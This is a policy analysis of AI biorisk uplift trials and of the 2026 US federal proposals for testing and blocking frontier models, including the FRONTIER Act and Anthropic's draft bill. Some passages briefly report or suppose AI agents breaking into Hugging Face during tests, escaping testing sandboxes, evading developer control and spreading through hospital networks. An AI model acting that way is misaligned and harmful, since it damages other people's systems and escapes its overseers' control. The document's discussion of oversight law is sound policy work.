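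Other features of the tests make AI look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Active Site switched off the models' safety filters, supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require anyone to obtain materials. The tasks were also separate exercises, some simplified, so completing them doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Nobody yet knows whether these features outweigh the reasons to think trials understate the danger.

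METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker question sets are still reliable. A company could release a model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next trial found a problem, but this would not work for open-weight models. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, since good filters take months to develop.

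### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that AI adds little to what people can already find. OpenAI's study found that dangerous information was easier to find online than the company had expected, and Mouton and colleagues thought the worrying answers in their study mostly repeated public material. If attacks are rare even though the information is available, something other than a lack of information must be preventing them.

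One reply is that finding information also takes skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting an organised answer to a question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. This advantage should raise success rates in uplift studies, but so far there is only weak evidence that it does so outside computer tasks.

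How much a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Most of the studies compared AI with the internet alone. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that instead compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing open model. That comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But it has the same drawback as Casado's moving baseline when used in a law covering the whole industry. A regulator could require both comparisons.

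The second objection is that practical skill matters more than information. Michael Imperiale, a retired microbiology professor, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. The Greek site Enikos, summarising a *New York Times* analysis in September 2026, reported that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers current chatbots' effect on the risk relatively limited. He thinks this could change as models built for biology improve.

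The laboratory trial supports this objection, because most novices failed with or without AI. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models gave some wrong advice, which suggests that the models' mistakes were also a barrier, and developers are reducing those mistakes. AI's benefit was also clearest in a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed this task, compared with 63% of those without.

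Sceptics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals. This is a good reason not to rely on a company's warning alone. But companies also have a reason to find no uplift, since a worrying result can delay a release or force them to restrict a product that customers want. OpenAI's and Amazon's studies both reported weak or no effects in biology.

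Independent trials would reduce the need to guess at companies' motives. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran it. Governments could fund the next trial themselves and agree beforehand on the comparison, the size of effect that would matter, and what developers must do if the result is inconclusive.

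## United States federal proposals in 2026: who must prove what before a model is tested or blocked

The American developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 were following their own policies. At the end of 2026, still no federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release or sets out how much evidence the government needs to block one. President Trump created a voluntary testing scheme in June, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Members of Congress have since put forward several proposals that would make testing compulsory. Most of these proposals would let the government stop a model, but two of the main ones would allow this only if the danger is "imminent", which a test before release may be unable to show.

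### A voluntary order with a classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

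Whether a model is covered depends only on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that could help make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered.

Officials have good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one. But a secret threshold prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies alike. The administration reportedly finished the wider framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

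The order does not formally require anyone to prove anything. A developer that expects bad results can stay out of the scheme, and one that takes part can still release its model after a worrying test. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained on the day of the signing that the scheme's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

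### Nineteen days without two models

The export controls of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the more widely available version of the same model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone to avoid breaking the rules, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

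The government's general reason was cybersecurity, but the evidence behind it does not appear to be public. It is also unclear which test or incident prompted the decision, how dangerous officials thought the models were, and what persuaded them to relent. They acted about seven weeks before the order's deadline for setting a threshold, so they may not have had an agreed threshold to apply.

Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He said the government was unprepared because officials had earlier dismissed the risks, which left it without the experts it needed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order was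 establishing a compulsory approval system.

Just Security had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, which the order did not invoke. The export controls relied on a different, existing law, so the order's promise not to create a licensing system gave Anthropic little protection.

Officials may still have been right to worry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on a version of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that the model was dangerous when used by skilled people. But the break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests, with the usual filters off, so limiting the number of customers would not have prevented it. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the June restrictions stopped a real danger or were a false positive.

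### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Its duties depend on computing power and company size, so they would apply even if the government had no evidence that a model was dangerous.

The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to assess whether each of its models could pose a catastrophic risk, a term defined much as it is in California. The developer would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

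Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company had reduced the risks enough for its models' benefits to outweigh them. This standard is close to Hinton's test of whether a model does more good than harm, and just as hard to apply. The bill leaves each assessor to propose methods for the department to approve.

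The company would not need the assessor's approval to release a model. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would require only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, with no technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided there was no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

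The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, and a restriction would end if officials did nothing. But officials would first have to convince the secretary. A developer could request a hearing at which the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but the secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would run the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

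The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but it specifies the standard of proof for lawsuits against the licensed assessors. Someone hurt in a disaster would need "clear and convincing evidence" of an assessor's wilful misconduct, a stricter standard than preponderance of the evidence.

Reporting an incident would require much less proof. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, and a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. In exchange, the bill would displace state laws such as California's SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

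The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require government testing before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to repeat the process after substantially modifying a model.

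The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

American drug law had a similar default from 1938 until Congress abolished it in 1962. The default protects companies from an agency that delays indefinitely, but it also lets an unexamined product go on sale when the agency is short of staff. METR counted four new frontier models in eight weeks during 2025, or about 26 a year. At that pace, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at once if each took 30 days, and four if each took 60. Reviews of modified models would add to the total.

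Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do it instead. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had already attacked a related plan for pre-release testing as a "DMV for AI", arguing that models would wait in a queue while China overtook the United States. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing the plan to drug and aircraft approvals that take years. A 60-day limit addresses much of that objection, although 60 days could still matter to a company whose rival is about to release a better model.

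### A duty of care in the Senate

Senate negotiators have discussed imposing a duty of care on AI developers, which would require them to show that they are taking reasonable precautions against harm. The main participants are Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask for proof of these precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products.

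This would put more of the burden on developers than the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do, and would change what they have to prove. A company can show that it tested a model, fixed the faults and secured its servers, even if nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster. But in September it was unclear what would count as "reasonable". A company that ran the same tests as its rivals might pass even if those tests were poor.

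Blocking a model would be a separate decision and might involve a federal court. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when a disagreement with Anthropic delayed it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

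### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

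Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. No other federal agency could suspend it. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have to tell the department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

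Anthropic called these "sensible policies". The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson's statement stressing that the bill would require testing, public findings and independent evaluation, and would let the government block dangerous models, a power it does not clearly have now.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government would be unable to regulate a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill ignored dangers such as AI-powered fraud. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the duties to test and disclose would still apply, but the government could not use the bill to block a model likely to kill 40 people.

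Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That last comparison is fair, since the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the decision later. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

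Anthropic said the bill represented the framework it had published in June, but the reported threshold is stricter than one of the framework's options. Anthropic (2026) had suggested letting an agency seek remedies when a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The danger had to be imminent only for faster remedies, such as a temporary block before a court ruled. The framework also suggested letting an agency block further releases by a developer that had not completed the required evaluations. Missing data would then be enough to keep a product off the market, as under Europe's chemicals law.

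The table compares the measures. The entries for the Senate talks and Anthropic's draft rely on press reports.

| Measure | Is testing compulsory? | Who must prove what, and to whom | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer can release the model |
| June export controls | No | Unclear, because the evidence is not public | No known time limit |
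| FRONTIER Act | Yes, based on computing power and company size | The commerce secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk, first at the department's own hearing | The restriction lapses after 45 or 90 days |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, before release | The developer must carry out the NSA's recommendations | The developer can release the model |
| Senate talks | Yes, if the government sends auditors | The developer must show the commerce secretary that its precautions are reasonable | Not settled |
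| Anthropic's draft | Yes | The Commerce Department must show a federal judge an imminent risk | The model stays available unless the judge suspends it |

### Can a test show that a danger is imminent?

The word "imminent" can describe either the harm or the risk of harm. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the harm must be imminent, the government has to show that someone will probably use the model in an attack soon. The test cannot show this because it measures what the model can do, not what its users will want. If only the risk must be imminent, a release planned for next week could be enough.

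The FRONTIER Act seems to take the second approach. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition lets the secretary act on a test result even if the disaster might be years away. But almost any catastrophic risk that exists today is "present", so a developer could argue that this reading makes "imminent" redundant. The power also appears under the heading of emergency orders, which supports a narrower reading.

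Anthropic's draft, as reported, also applies "imminent" to the risk. Without a definition like the FRONTIER Act's, a judge might well expect the harm itself to be close. California's motor vehicle regulator read the term broadly in November when it called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", although nobody had been hurt. But the regulator could cite repeated incidents on public roads, and an unreleased model has no such record.

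The narrow reading would affect the three dangers in Anthropic's draft differently:

- **Loss of control.** If a developer's agents are already attacking another company during a test, the harm is under way and officials can show it from computer logs.
- **Cyberattacks.** A test might reveal that a model can exploit an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. Attackers could use the model within hours of release, so a judge might accept that the harm was imminent.
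- **Biological weapons.** Making a weapon would probably take months of laboratory work. Even if the release of a model made an attack certain, the attack would not be imminent on the day of release.

A harm can be just as serious when it is a long way off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model adds two percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack costing $100 billion. That adds about 0.17 percentage points of risk each month, which few judges would call imminent, but it adds $2 billion to the expected loss over the year. If blocking the model for that year would prevent the added risk and cost $500 million, it would be worthwhile.

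The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a court order to the developer would achieve little by the time an attack was imminent. A law could instead require the government to show that waiting would remove the last good chance to prevent the harm. The government would still have to show that the harm was likely enough to justify a block, but not that it was imminent.

### Why it should be hard to halt a model

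A weak standard would lead to many mistaken blocks. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, if a regulator blocked every model the test flagged, more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. Each mistake could take a useful tool away from hospitals, programmers and people defending computer networks.

Officials could also use safety as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls. The lack of public evidence makes it hard to rule out that the controls were retaliation, though the earlier ban does not prove that they were. Leicht's *Locked Down* accepts that the security risks are real but warns against leaving frontier AI to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The NSA's central role in both the June order and the American AI Security Act makes this concern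 more pressing.

The FRONTIER Act would also help a developer answer the case against it by giving it access, at a hearing, to all the information behind an order. The secretary would have to publish final orders with redactions. Anthropic's framework suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards and letting an agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Anthropic would benefit from such limits, but so would any other company in a dispute with the government.

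These are strong reasons to require good evidence, an explanation and an independent judge, but weaker reasons to require that the harm be imminent, because a judge can examine evidence of a distant danger as well as a near one. Requiring imminence would prevent some abuse, but it would also prevent justified blocks on models whose dangers take months to appear.

Requiring a judge's approval in advance could also delay an urgent response. If agents were spreading through hospital networks, even a day's wait for a hearing could be serious. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by allowing a temporary order first, but a developer might then wait up to 45 days before any court could review it. Earlier access to a judge would protect developers better without delaying the government's first response.

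### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader powers than those reported in the company's draft. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises his principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would have to test models. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release because of an "unacceptable risk".

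A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, so this standard is better suited to testing before release. It is also vaguer, because one official might consider a 0.1% chance of a disaster unacceptable while another might tolerate 5%. Its effect would depend largely on how the law defined "unacceptable."

Amodei also wants evaluators inside AI companies and a limit on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors. He says states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, which is hard to reconcile with the draft bill's override of state rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi supports many of the principles but doubts that required risk reports would have much effect, because a company could satisfy the wording without honestly assessing its risks. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept a separate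 one as its own policy.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He argued that they needed no federal permission or approval process, because they led the industry and already risked large lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

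Competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a better argument about cost, that only large established companies could afford the new duties. How true this is depends on the thresholds. Most of the FRONTIER Act would not apply to a start-up with $20 million in revenue, and the Act's licensed assessors would examine only companies with billions in revenue. The argument would be stronger if Congress applied the same requirements to every developer.

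Ensuring that evaluators are independent is a harder problem. The same article alleges that METR has financial and personal links to Anthropic, and says Anthropic is paying consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An evaluator with that much at stake might hesitate to report an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to show they are independent of the industry before receiving a licence, but the companies would still choose and pay them.

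Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite: wanting a threshold so high that the government could hardly ever stop its models. Both criticisms could be true, since a large company might benefit from rules that required a lot of paperwork but made it hard to block a product. That possibility is a reason for Congress to check the thresholds carefully, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary.

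### After the November elections

None of the bills had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July and was still awaiting action there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The American AI Security Act went to committee in November. Both will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The senators were seeking support in September but had not published an agreed text, according to Semafor.

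Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that a bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Trump said in September that existing powers were already adequate.

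Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" might attract enough votes to survive a veto, while a strong general law probably would not. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already introduced a bill in July that would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Unless Congress also decides who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, the government could turn to export controls, as it did in June.
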